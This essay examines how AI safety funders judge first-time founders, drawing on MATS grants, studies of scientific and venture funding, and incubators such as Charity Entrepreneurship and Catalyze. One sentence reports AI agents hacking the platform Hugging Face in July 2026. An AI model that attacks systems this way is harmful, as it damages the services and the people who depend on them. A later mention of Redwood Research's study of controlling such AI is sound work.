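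Nobody can count the AI catastrophes an organization prevented, so funders look for intermediate results, which can mislead. For example, many MATS alumni now do safety work at the largest AI companies. Someone who thinks such staff make those companies safer will call that a hit, while someone who thinks they mostly help the companies look responsible may call it a failure, or even harm. More time won't settle this if they disagree about how the companies affect the world.

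Occasionally an outside event supplies better evidence. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their users, started with Coefficient Giving's help. After AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI called in Redwood as one of two key outside groups, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. A company in trouble had a strong reason to choose competent people, so the choice is a good sign of Redwood's expertise, though it doesn't give a funder a number to use for *V*.

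Funders also hear less criticism than other people do. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris the joke that someone who becomes a philanthropist never tells a bad joke again, because everybody laughs. Grantees have an interest in describing their work as a success, and so do the staff who recommended it. Coefficient Giving tries to limit this by having grantmakers forecast the odds of success and checking the forecasts against results. It also rejects projects if it isn't sure what success would look like. These practices make its judgements more honest, but the second may count against a newcomer whose idea is still vague.

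Berger favors long shots less than he used to. He wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he once expected the best grants to be either very safe or very risky. Safe grants let a funder learn quickly from results, while the possible gains from risky ones, especially those meant to prevent global catastrophes, could make up for the lack of learning. He now thinks excellent grants exist at every level of risk in between. If so, a funder can choose a moderately safe project over a risky newcomer without losing expected value.

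### MATS and the other published successes

The best-documented early bet in AI safety is the $250,000 that Open Philanthropy gave in 2019 to the student side project that became MATS. The students, connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Among the cases Open Philanthropy has published, this is about as close as any to backing unproven founders. Berger admits in his letter that many grantees that later became important didn't look important at the start.

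After its initial $250,000 grant, Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 for the first programme under the MATS name. Its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records another $1,008,127 for the second cohort, and $2,047,268 followed for the third. The four grants total $3.5 million, 14 times the first. Open Philanthropy increased its support as the programme grew, so it never had to risk the full amount on a group of students. The three later grants went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an established charity that worked with the Stanford group.

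By 2026, MATS reported that over 80 percent of its alumni worked full-time in AI safety and security. Kidd said that 10 percent of alumni from before 2025 had founded safety organizations or teams, such as Apollo and Timaeus. If even a few of these organizations would not exist without MATS, the original grant was a bargain. But some alumni would have entered the field anyway, and both figures come from MATS. Berger disclosed that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025, long after the early grants.

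It is also unclear whose ability the funder spotted. The students had a good idea and started MATS, but other people did much of the work of building it. The workshop that Kidd credits with helping MATS grow took place at least two years after the first grant. A grantmaker who had judged whether the students could run a large organization would not have been assessing the people who later built it.

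A second example, from outside AI, is Brian Hanlon, who in 2015 worked for the US Forest Service and campaigned in his spare time for California to allow more housing. An Open Philanthropy grant let him campaign full-time. He later founded California YIMBY, which helped pass a 2025 state law that allows blocks of flats near frequent public transport and could lead to hundreds of thousands of new homes. Before the grant, Hanlon had no organization, much like the cloud engineer who wants to build tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour.

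These examples show that unproven founders sometimes produce hits, but not how often, because the funder chose which stories to tell. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which Coefficient Giving wrote to attract donors, lists about nine successes in AI safety, including Epoch AI, Redwood and BlueDot, and no failures. A funder that made 1,000 grants to get ten successes would be a tenth as good at choosing as one that made 100, but both could publish the same list. Hazell added that many of the most impressive successes he knew of were too sensitive to describe, so readers would have to trust him.

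Funders admit some failures, mostly in other fields. Coefficient Giving names three disappointments. Its work on gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through wild mosquitoes to fight malaria, has advanced the science but not yet saved lives. Its campaign for pandemic preparedness won little of the public money it sought, and many of its science grants stalled or made no real difference to their fields. Tuna, in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, also mentioned failed science grants and conceded that the line between a productive bet and pure speculation isn't always obvious in advance. She and Berger regret moving too slowly on lead poisoning. None of these accounts gives a failure rate or names a failed AI safety organization, which is harder to do in public than admitting one's own slowness because a small group's staff still need jobs.

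In 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave $157 million through more than 200 grants. If the funder published its original forecast for each grant alongside the result in a few years, outsiders could see how often the long shots succeeded and whether first-time founders did worse than forecast.

### Scientists with permission to fail

Science allows a better test, because researchers can count papers and citations. In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two and urged him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and it led to a Nobel Prize in 2007. Capecchi later wrote that if he hadn't produced strong results in time, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly.

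In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso asked whether more patient funding leads to more work of this kind. They studied 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research charity, appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI typically funds scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction, reviews them leniently the first time, and keeps paying for two years if it drops them. The study compared them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on NIH grants, which usually lasted three years, paid for a specified project and were hard to renew after a failure.

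HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, so a simple comparison would have overstated its effect. Azoulay and colleagues removed 49 people who had no good match in the other group. They then gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists, and compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments. HHMI scientists published 39 percent more papers than expected, including 55 percent more in the most cited 5 percent and 97 percent more in the top 1 percent. They also had 35 percent more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment.

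Hits-based giving predicts this combination of more hits and more flops. If HHMI had merely picked scientists who were about to do well, there would be no obvious reason for the extra flops. However, the study couldn't rule out that the selection panels were good at spotting people who were about to try something bold.

Two other facts limit what the study shows about founders. HHMI scientists had generous budgets and did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. The break-even formula depends on value per dollar, so a funder can't conclude from the study that this kind of grant would beat its alternatives. HHMI also considered only people who had already run a laboratory and usually had a major paper of their own, and Azoulay and colleagues warned that the results might not apply to scientists with more modest talent. The study supports giving proven people the freedom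 to fail, which is much like what Coefficient Giving says it does, but it provides almost no evidence about backing unproven people.

Tolerating failure can also weaken the incentive to work hard. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) uses an economic model to show that rewards that encourage risk-taking conflict with rewards that encourage hard work. When a project fails, the funder often can't tell whether the scientist tried something difficult or didn't try very hard. This is even harder to judge with an unknown founder, because the grantmaker has no earlier work for comparison. HHMI partly solved the problem by being lenient only at the first review. It dropped 15.5 percent of its scientists then and 28 percent of the rest at the second review, when their output first clearly affected the decision.

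This patience may be hard to copy in AI safety. The HHMI scientists looked no better than the others for the first three years and pulled ahead only four to five years after their appointment. Coefficient Giving's pre-seed grants last 9 to 18 months. MATS had only five fellows in its first cohort, about two years after the first grant. A similar founder could easily look like a failure when her money ran out. But Coefficient Giving also thinks that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, so a hit that takes five years to appear might come too late to matter.

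## Whether a track record predicts a founder's success

Funders are right to ask for a track record if founders who have succeeded before are much more likely to succeed again. If they are only slightly more likely, requiring one turns away many able people for little gain. Coefficient Giving says past performance predicts future results, but gives no figures. The best data come from companies that raised venture capital, because it is easier to tell whether a company succeeded than whether a safety organization did.

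### How founders do the second time

*Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) studied 8,753 people who founded venture-backed companies, mainly between 1986 and 2000. It counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007. It adjusted for differences in industry, year, location, the company's age and stage, and its investors' experience.

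| Founder's history | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Succeeded with an earlier company | 30.3% |
| Failed with an earlier company | 21.8% |
| No earlier venture-backed company | 20.9% |

A past success raised a founder's chance of succeeding again by about nine percentage points, a relative increase of nearly half, while a past failure made almost no difference. In a comparison of companies instead of individual founders, those with someone on the team who had failed before were about four points more likely to succeed, but the advantage shrank to about one point among companies backed by the same investor. The study therefore gives little support to a funder's preference for people who have "done it before" regardless of how it went.

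Successful founders repeated their success partly through good timing. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52 percent eventually went public, compared with 18 percent of those founded in 1985. Founders who had picked a good industry and year the first time tended to do so again, which suggests that their timing was more than luck.

Investors' experience mattered too, but only for founders without a past success. First-time founders succeeded 20.9 percent of the time with more experienced investors and 14.3 percent with less experienced ones. For founders who had already succeeded, the figures were 32.2 and 31.6 percent. Experienced investors may have been better at spotting promising newcomers or at helping them. Either way, a funder with skilled staff and enough time can partly make up for a founder's missing track record.

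The study covers only founders who raised money, so it can't show how the people investors turned away would have done. Some of its "first-time" founders may also have previously started companies without venture capital. Of the founders who started a second company, 36.7 percent had succeeded with their first, compared with 24.3 percent of those who founded only one. Many who failed either didn't try again or couldn't raise the money, and those who did return were probably better than the typical founder who fails.

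More recent data show a larger gap. *When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) analysed 4,500 anonymized founder profiles, 9 percent of them labelled successful. In the part of the data used to build the model, founders who had never sold a company or taken one public succeeded 8.5 percent of the time. The rate was 22.8 percent for founders with one such exit and 60 percent for those with two, though few founders had any. These rates are not adjusted for industry or anything else, which may be one reason the gap is so much wider than in the older study.

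Among founders without an exit, Ihlamur found almost nothing in their careers that separated successes from failures. More than 120 experiments tested combinations of education, seniority, employers and changes of industry. The best single predictor was a match between a founder's background and the company's industry, which raised the success rate by only 38 percent. On a separate set of 4,500 founders, the finished model predicted that 224 would succeed. Of those, 73 did, but the model missed another 332 founders who succeeded. On average, the founders it wrongly predicted would succeed had more prestigious degrees than the ones it got right. Ihlamur concluded that better predictions would need information that a career history doesn't contain, such as the quality of the idea and the rest of the team.

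A founding record may also be a proxy for qualities the founder already had. In *Serial Entrepreneurs and the Macroeconomy*, De Vera, Félix and colleagues (2025) use administrative data to show that firms whose owners have had several companies are rare but more likely to grow fast. They attribute this largely to the owners' education and ability and to the firms' lower debts. If so, a funder that could measure ability directly would rely less on a founder's record, but funders find ability hard to measure.

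Experience in the relevant industry is useful even to people who have never founded anything. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones, Kim and Miranda, 2020) used US government records of firms and their owners. The founders of the fastest-growing one in 1,000 new firms were 45 on average when they started. That average alone doesn't show that older founders have better odds, because many founders are middle-aged. The study also found that founders who had worked in the same industry succeeded at much higher rates. For AI safety, this favours an engineer with ten years at a cloud-computing company over a 23-year-old with good blog posts, even though both are first-time founders.

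### Why most successes still come from newcomers

Founders with a track record can have better odds and still produce only a small share of the successes, because there are so few of them. The sample that Gompers and colleagues used contains 8,753 first companies, counted once for each founder, and 1,037 later ones. Before any adjustment, 25.3 percent of the first companies and 29.1 percent of the later ones succeeded. First-time founders therefore had about 2,215 successes, or 88 percent of the total, and repeat founders had about 302. In Ihlamur's data, about nine in ten successful founders had no earlier exit.

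Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people want money to start organizations. A hundred of them have founded a successful organization before, and 30 percent of those would succeed again. Twenty percent of the other 900 would succeed. The experienced founders are better bets, but they would produce only 30 of the 210 possible successes.

If the funder can afford 50 grants and knows nothing else about the applicants, it should give them all to experienced founders. It can then expect 15 successes, compared with 10 from newcomers. If it can afford 500 grants, it should back all 100 experienced founders and 400 newcomers, for about 110 successes. If it refused newcomers, it would have 30 successes and most of its money left over. Requiring a track record therefore makes more sense for a small fund than for one that struggles to spend its budget.

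How much a track record matters also depends on the size of the grant. In the earlier break-even example, a $300,000 grant was worth making if the chance of success exceeded 2 percent, and a $5 million grant if it exceeded 25.5 percent. If, for illustration, AI safety founders had the same odds as the founders in the 2010 study, both first-time and previously successful founders would easily qualify for the small grant, but only previously successful founders, with about a 30 percent chance of success, would qualify for the large one.

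### What investors respond to

*Attracting Early Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2014) tested how much investors care about founders' backgrounds. In the summer of 2013, AngelList, a website where start-ups look for investors, sent nearly 17,000 emails about 21 real start-ups to about 4,500 investors. Each email described the company's idea. The researchers randomly hid or showed information about the founding team, the company's progress (such as revenue or new users) and its existing investors. They recorded who clicked to learn more.

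Of the investors who opened an email, 16.5 percent clicked. Information about the team raised the click rate by 2.2 percentage points, or about 13 percent, while information about progress or existing investors had no clear effect. Investors who had never invested before responded to all three kinds of information. Investors who clicked were 15 percentage points more likely to ask for an introduction and 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to invest.

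AngelList showed the "team" information when, for example, the founders had attended a university such as Stanford or worked at a company such as Google, so it often wasn't a record of founding companies. The experiment therefore shows that investors care who the founders are, but not that they require them to have started a company before. It measured investors' interest rather than the start-ups' success, though the published version (2017) offers evidence that choosing companies by their teams is a rational strategy.

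*Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that a track record predicts a founder's success. Jang and Kaplan obtained the records of one early-stage venture capital firm, which had considered more than 8,000 start-ups and scored some of them on team, market, product and the prospects of a profitable sale. The firm had some skill, since the companies it invested in did better than those it scored and passed over, which in turn did better than those it never scored. Its team scores predicted whether a start-up would raise its first $1 million or so from any venture firm, but not whether it would raise larger rounds or eventually succeed. The market and product scores were better predictors of those later outcomes. Jang and Kaplan think venture capitalists may give the team too much weight when they first invest.

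The evidence comes from a single firm, and a team score reflects more than a track record. But the evidence is still a warning for grantmakers who judge the person before the plan. A team can look so good that every investor wants to meet it and still be building something of little use.

Investors also judge the same record differently depending on the founder's gender. *Financing the Next VC-Backed Startup* (Hebert, Yimfor and Tookes, 2025) found that investors rewarded men who had founded a company before, whether it had succeeded or failed. Women got smaller deals after a failure and no larger deals after a success. A woman's failure also hurt unrelated women who sought money from the same investors. Given how little a past failure changed a founder's odds in the 2010 study, both the men's bonus and the women's penalty for failing are hard to justify.

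### How a grant becomes a track record

A track record can be partly the product of earlier funding. Gompers and colleagues thought this explained some of their own results. Once a founder is known for a success, good engineers are more willing to join her next company and customers more willing to rely on it, so the company does better than it would on her skill alone.

*Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?*, by Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues, reports an experiment in which AngelList's job site told randomly chosen job seekers that a start-up had a top-tier investor. This significantly increased interest in the start-up, including from strong candidates, and the effect was larger for younger companies. Telling job seekers that a start-up had recently raised money made no difference, so the benefit came from the investor's name.

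The clearest test of how much difference one lucky grant can make comes from science. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examines a Dutch programme that gives €250,000 grants to recent PhD graduates. The programme ranks applicants and funds everyone above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly identical on paper, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant and not to talent.

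| Later result | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Became a full professor | 28% | 19% |

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much research money as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the first grant. But their publications and citations showed no jump at the cut-off. The first grant helped them win more grants without visibly improving their science, although it may have given them time to write better proposals.

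The losers were less likely than the winners to apply for a mid-career grant, and about 25 percent of those who applied won one, compared with 44 percent of the earlier winners who applied. The losers had not left science or moved abroad. If they had applied as often as the winners but kept their own success rate, about 15 percent of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10 percent, which would have closed roughly a third of the gap.

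Later research suggests that the effect is usually smaller. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with 14 programmes at six funders in Europe and North America. Near the cut-off, 20 percent of early winners later won another grant, compared with 18 percent of losers, a difference that could be due to chance. But in their statistical model of almost 110,000 applications, earlier winners were more likely to apply again. An applicant of average quality had a 36 percent chance of reapplying within five years after a win and a 29 percent chance after a loss. Reviewers did not clearly favour earlier winners. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of British medical researchers, also found that early grants led to more research income but to no other overall difference in academic output, though women who won them gained citations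 and influence.

These results suggest that discouragement matters at least as much as favouritism. Bol and his co-authors suggested telling rejected applicants how close they came, a remedy that costs almost nothing. AI safety funders often give rejected applicants no feedback, so a founder who just missed the bar may conclude that she never had a chance.

The same process could easily happen in AI safety. Suppose two equally able engineers want to build tools that detect dangerous AI behaviour, and a funder has one pre-seed grant of $200,000 left. The winner spends a year building a prototype with one employee. When she applies for a seed grant, she can show the prototype, a reference from the employee and the approval of another funder. The loser has gone back to her old job and has the same plan as before. The winner now has a better chance of success, so a grantmaker who chooses her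 is probably right, but her advantage came from the first grant.

Track records still have some value, since the winner may have learned how to manage someone. But funders' own earlier decisions caused some of the shortage of founders with a record, and paying for more first attempts would produce more people who have one. In the 2010 study, however, founders who had failed once did little better than newcomers, so failed attempts may not teach as much as people in the field often assume.

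### The founders of well-known AI safety organizations

In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd named 16 organizations as his central examples of success. The table shows what is widely known about the earlier careers of the founders of 11 of them, usually one founder from each. "None known" means that no example is well known, though there may have been one. Biographies tend to leave out small projects that failed, so the last two columns are less reliable than the one on research.

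| Organization and founder | Research before | Management before | Founding before |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI: Eliezer Yudkowsky | Online essays | None known | None known |
| MATS: students linked to Stanford | Little | None known | None known |
| Redwood Research: Buck Shlegeris | Worked at MIRI, few papers | None known | None known |
| METR: Beth Barnes | Researcher at OpenAI | None known | None known |
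| Apollo Research: Marius Hobbhahn | Papers during a PhD | None known | None known |
| FAR.AI: Adam Gleave | Papers during a PhD | None known | None known |
| Center for AI Safety: Dan Hendrycks | Widely cited papers | None known | None known |
| GovAI: Allan Dafoe | Professor of political science | Academic projects | None known |
| Transluce: Jacob Steinhardt | Professor of computer science | University research group | None known |
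| Goodfire: Eric Ho | Little | Ran a recruitment company | Co-founded that company |
| LawZero: Yoshua Bengio | Pioneer of deep learning | Ran a large AI institute | The institute and a company |

Only Ho and Bengio had a well-known record of founding organizations, so a funder that insisted on one would have turned down most of the people on this list. Most of them did have a research record, though, and the professors had at least supervised other people's work. The clearest cases of unproven founders are Yudkowsky and the students who started MATS, which other people later built up. Yudkowsky had no degree and was about 20 when he started MIRI, one of the oldest groups in the field. Shlegeris is a borderline case because he had published little, but a funder could have asked his colleagues at MIRI about him.

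Judging founders one at a time misses how co-founders combine their strengths. Ho's co-founders at Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, include Tom McGrath, who had done that kind of research at Google DeepMind. Ho had a record as a founder and McGrath had one as a researcher, but neither had both.

The list can't show how often first-time founders fail, because it includes only organizations that survived and that Kidd admires. We can treat the nine organizations without a well-known founding record as the work of first-time founders, and the other two as the work of experienced ones. If 18 first-time founders and 4 experienced ones had tried, half of each group would have succeeded. If 180 first-time founders had tried instead of 18, only 5 percent of them would have succeeded, but the list would look the same. Nobody has counted the failed attempts. The list also can't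 show whether research records are common because researchers make better founders or because funders prefer them.

People disagree about what counts as success in AI safety, whereas venture capitalists can check whether a company went public. Habryka has criticized MATS, and another commenter accused it of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real technical problems in favour of mentors who worked on easier but useless ones. When Kidd praised some newer organizations, including Goodfire and Transluce, Habryka was much more pessimistic and offered a bet on how they would look in five years, to be judged by a small panel of trusted people.

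### What carries over from companies

Some of the skills that help a company founder succeed a second time are also useful in a safety organization, such as hiring well, raising money and noticing when a plan isn't working. Skill at timing probably carries over too. A group that can test AI models for dangerous abilities is far more useful if it is ready when governments start asking for such tests than if it starts three years later. Someone who has built a profitable company of 50 people has therefore shown some of the skills needed to run a safety organization.

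Past success in business is much weaker evidence that a founder will choose a problem worth solving when there are no customers to correct a mistake. To use track records sensibly, a funder has to ask which risk worries it most in a particular project. The main risk is probably poor research judgement for the founder of a four-person research group, and poor management for the founder of a training programme that has to house and teach 100 people.

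The success rates themselves don't apply to AI safety organizations. They come from companies that investors had already chosen, many of them founded during the 1990s boom, and a charity can't go public. The nearest substitute would be to count grant renewals and larger grants as successes. But the funders who decide on those already value track records, so a study using this measure would partly reflect their continued preference for people they had favored before.

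AI safety grantmakers also have fewer chances than venture capitalists to become good at judging newcomers. An experienced venture capitalist has watched dozens of companies go public or collapse, and can compare each result with their first impression of the founder. Until grantmakers have similar experience, they will be tempted to rely on track records even where these predict little, unless they can first watch a newcomer work on something small.

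## What small first grants and incubators show about founders with no history

A funder can learn about a newcomer's work before risking a large sum. The methods range in cost from a half-hour phone call with one of the newcomer's former colleagues to a grant that pays the newcomer for a year. The funder learns something different from each, and an applicant who knows what the funder wants can fake part of the evidence.

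### Ways to judge a stranger

References cover the longest period of an applicant's work. A former manager knows whether someone finishes dull tasks, admits mistakes and keeps good staff, which an application form can't show. But applicants choose their own referees, and few people criticize a friend in writing. A grantmaker learns more by calling colleagues the applicant didn't name, or by asking referees whether they would leave their jobs to work for the applicant.

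A written plan used to be fair evidence of how well a founder understood a problem. An AI model can now produce a polished theory of change in minutes, so it is more useful to ask what the founder has learned by testing the plan. Constellation, a Berkeley research centre that houses more than 25 AI safety organizations, asks applicants to its Founders Residency how they have tested their idea, and interviews the strongest candidates. An engineer who wants to build tools to detect dangerous AI behaviour should be able to say which companies she has approached and which of her assumptions they rejected.

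Work tests ask applicants to do a sample of the job. Charity Entrepreneurship, which recruits people to start charities, mostly in global health and animal welfare, published details of its 2019 selection. It put 145 applicants through a form, two interviews and two tasks of several hours each, and accepted 17. Staff spent 213 hours on the process, about an hour and a half per applicant. Successful applicants did not need an advanced degree, a famous university or professional experience relevant to founding a charity.

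Scores on the two interviews correlated at 0.62, but interview scores correlated with task scores at only about 0.2. Charity Entrepreneurship thought this was because interviews and tasks measure different abilities, though noisy scoring would also produce a low correlation. It reported that interview scores matched its final decisions better than task scores did, but staff used the scores to make those decisions, so this doesn't show that interviews predict good charities. Applicants can improve their task results by working longer than they should or getting help. One applicant spent nearly eight hours on a task that the report listed as taking three to five.

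A trial project lasts weeks or months and shows whether someone makes progress without a manager. A founder can game it by choosing something easy that looks impressive, such as a demonstration that works on only one example. The funder can make this harder by agreeing with the founder beforehand on what result would count as failure.

Co-founder matching shows how people behave when they disagree. Charity Entrepreneurship's participants try out several partners and ideas during an eight-week course. Samantha Kagel, who runs its parent organization, Ambitious Impact, said in Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026) that co-founders falling out is a common reason for failure, so staff now try to get participants to have more conflict early and watch how they resolve it. Participants can be on their best behaviour for eight weeks, but that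 is harder to keep up under pressure than in an interview.

A small grant with the prospect of a larger one comes closest to the real job of running an organization, because the founder has to spend money, perhaps hire someone, and decide what to do when the plan goes wrong. But the prospect of a larger grant also gives her a reason to spend the first one preparing her next application. If the money lasts only three months, she has to start fundraising almost immediately, and she may avoid problems that are too hard to show progress on in that time.

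### What a trial is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 unknown founders each ask for a $2 million seed grant. Five are able and would each do $30 million of good, and the others would achieve nothing. A funder that backs all 100 spends $200 million to get $150 million of good, a loss of $0.5 million per applicant.

Now suppose the funder first gives each of them $0.2 million for a trial, which 80 percent of the able founders and 10 percent of the rest pass. The trials cost $20 million. On average, 4 able founders and 9.5 others pass, and their seed grants cost $27 million. The four successes are worth $120 million, so the funder gains $73 million, or $0.73 million per applicant. It rejects one able founder but avoids more than 80 seed grants that would have achieved nothing.

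The result depends on how well the trial separates the able from the rest.

| Able founders who pass | Others who pass | Able share of those who pass | Gain per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | No trial | 5% | −$0.5m |
| 80% | 10% | 30% | $0.73m |
| 50% | 10% | 21% | $0.31m |
| 80% | 40% | 10% | $0.16m |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | $0.07m |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | −$0.45m |

If applicants learn to imitate success, a trial can lose most of its value even if it still identifies 80 percent of the able founders. The gain disappears once about 48 percent of the other applicants pass. Habryka worries about people who study the selection process. By this rough estimate, a funder can tolerate many such impostors as long as its trial stops more than half of them.

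With the original pass rates, the trial is worth funding for founders with about a 2 to 22 percent chance of being able. Below that range, the trial isn't worth even $0.2 million. Above it, the funder should skip the trial and make the seed grant immediately, because one able founder in five would fail the trial. A funder is therefore not being inconsistent if it gives a well-known researcher $10 million within two weeks but asks an unproven founder to start with a pilot.

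Giving applicants a $2,000 work test before the trial would cut the funder's total spending from $47 million to about $19 million, while the gain per applicant would barely change, at $0.77 million. This assumes that the test passes 80 percent of the able founders and 30 percent of the rest, so only about a third of the applicants go on to the trial. It also assumes that errors in the test and the trial are unrelated, but a less able founder who talks well enough to pass one may well pass the other.

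### Government grants to young firms

The best evidence on small first grants comes from the US Department of Energy, where small firms compete for a first grant of about $150,000 and the winners can apply nine months later for about $1 million more. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, compared firms that narrowly won the first grant with firms that narrowly lost, the same approach as in the Dutch study of young scientists. A first grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent, with most of the effect appearing within two years. It also increased patents and revenue.

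Firms that had more trouble raising money gained more from the grant. Howell also concluded that the award probably did not help firms by signaling their quality. This suggests that young firms used the money to do work that investors could then judge, whereas the Dutch winners' science didn't visibly improve.

The second grant had almost no measurable effect. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell explains that nearly 40 percent of first-stage winners never applied for it, and that firms with venture capital were especially likely not to apply. The rules excluded firms that had changed their business strategy or were mostly owned by investors, so the larger grant attracted weaker firms. An AI safety funder could make the same mistake by requiring a founder to carry out her original plan, even though the pilot was meant to help her find its flaws.

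Howell and colleagues also studied competitions run by the US Air Force. Conventional competitions asked for narrowly specified technologies, while an open competition let firms propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. The open competition attracted younger firms with less history of defence contracts. Winning it increased the chance that the military adopted the firm's technology and that the firm raised venture capital, whereas winning a conventional competition had neither effect. This is a reason for funders to keep some open calls even if they prefer to design projects and headhunt founders for them.

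These were existing companies with a technology to develop, so they were further along than a person with only a plan. Santoleri et al. also report that recent research on such grants, including the more rigorous work, has found mixed results. Howell measured whether the first grant helped firms, not whether it helped officials recognize good ones. If a small grant makes a founder better, a funder will see good results from its trial grants even when it is bad at choosing founders.

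### The longest record

Charity Entrepreneurship has run since 2018 and helped launch more than 50 charities. Its staff research promising ideas, then look for people to carry them out. About 85 percent of participants get first-year funding from a network of donors. In *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder and CEO Joey Savoie*, Savoie put the average seed grant at £100,000. The four charities in Ambitious Impact's *Announcing four new charities!* (2025) raised $696,000 between them.

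About a quarter of the charities shut down within two years. Kagel thinks that share could be higher, and she sees the real failures as the charities that continue for years with middling results. The programme also learned from some closures. The Maternal Health Initiative, for example, closed after its own data showed that the published evidence behind its idea was weak.

The successes include the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which works with governments in more than 40 countries, and Ansh, which trains hospital nurses in India to help mothers keep premature babies warm against their skin. GiveWell, an outside charity evaluator, gave Ansh nearly $2 million to expand.

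An earlier progress report, *After launch how are CE charities progressing*, covered the first 23 charities. They had received $1.88 million in launch grants and then raised more than $22.5 million, about 12 times as much. The programme estimated that 40 percent matched or beat the most cost-effective charities in their fields, 40 percent were doing some good, and 20 percent had closed or might close. Readers thought the estimate for the top group was implausibly high. One pointed out that an incubator will tend to rate its charities as effective if it judges them with the same research it used to pick their ideas. Savoie accepted the concern and thought the best answer was evaluation by outsiders such as GiveWell.

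This record is good evidence that people who have never run a charity can run one well. It is weaker evidence about AI safety, because Charity Entrepreneurship removes the hardest parts of the job. Its founders receive an idea that somebody else has researched, and they can measure how many babies survived within a year or two. The 2019 selection also favoured applicants who already knew about effective altruism. About 30 percent of applicants had little or no familiarity with it, and the programme accepted none of them.

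### An early attempt that closed

The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project tried something similar from April 2020 to May 2021 for organizations meant to benefit humanity's long-term future, including AI safety groups. Three people ran it at various times with money from Open Philanthropy and spent about $300,000. More than 250 people answered a survey as actual or would-be founders, but fewer than 25 had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and longtermist work. The team concluded that talent was likely to be a serious bottleneck. However, Charity Entrepreneurship's experience suggests that some people without strong records would have done well.

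The team gave ten people ten weeks of part-time coaching and small stipends to develop ideas. This took about $80,000 and 1,300 hours of staff and advisers' time. Of the seven groups at the end, five asked for money and three received offers. One person accepted $53,000 for six months to study practical ways to protect people's health and productivity. The other two offers were $30,000 for three months and $16,000 towards a career change. Both recipients seemed likely to decline and had found other things to do.

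Funders didn't fully trust the participants to succeed on their own, so they preferred short grants with frequent checks. The team admitted to being too enthusiastic about its participants and not testing the limits of their expertise. But a three-month grant is a poor test of people with good alternatives, because they can turn it down.

The team then tried to match founders with existing ideas. It chose 15 and looked for a respected adviser for each, but an adviser assessed candidates for only one. Most of the other ideas needed more research, lost their adviser's support or needed help that the team couldn't promise. Finding people was easier. Of the 50 the team approached, 90 percent replied and 24 percent applied to lead a project. This supports the view of headhunters at Coefficient Giving that good candidates exist but don't apply, though it doesn't show that the people who applied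 would succeed.

The project closed mainly because one staff member took another job, one went to graduate school, and the third did not want to lead it alone. *What we learned from a year incubating longtermist entrepreneurship* warns against copying Y Combinator in this field and against encouraging people to attempt projects they can't carry out. A commenter drew the opposite lesson, that the programme had never been very entrepreneurial and had ended up much like any other effective altruism activity. One accepted offer from a part-time course is too little evidence to show which of them is right.

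### Incubators for AI safety

Catalyze ran the first sizeable AI safety incubator in London in the winter of 2024–25. More than 200 people applied, and 11 organizations took part. Catalyze's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* had proposed to pair researchers with talented entrepreneurs or generalists, but at least seven of the 11 organizations listed a single founder at the end. Two of those founders, Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau, both wanted to automate safety research and later teamed up as Coordinal Research.

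Catalyze reported how much three of its teams had raised through its circle of donors. The amounts the teams had requested are from its cohort announcement.

| Organization | Money sought | Money raised through the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Luthien | $500,000 | Nearly $190,000 |
| Coordinal Research | $500,000 in all, as two separate projects | $110,000 |
| Wiser Human | $400,000 | $15,000 |

Catalyze chose these three as promising examples, and even they had raised well under half of what they wanted, though they may have found more elsewhere. Catalyze has since said that it has incubated about 15 organizations and most have raised at least $100,000. But some of that money came from donors Catalyze had brought together for the purpose. According to Catalyze's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*, funding rounds consist mainly of teams from its own programme, so a grant from the network is not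 an independent judgement of the team.

Few of the founders were complete beginners. Luthien's Jai Dhyani said he had no idea how to build a company or a nonprofit when he started at Catalyze, but he had been through MATS and had more than a decade of machine learning experience at large technology companies. The founder of TamperSec, which protects AI chips from physical tampering, had spent ten years developing products, and Catalyze listed three other organizations that had already supported the company, including SFF. The pilot therefore shows more about first-time founders with careers that funders could check than about unproven ones.

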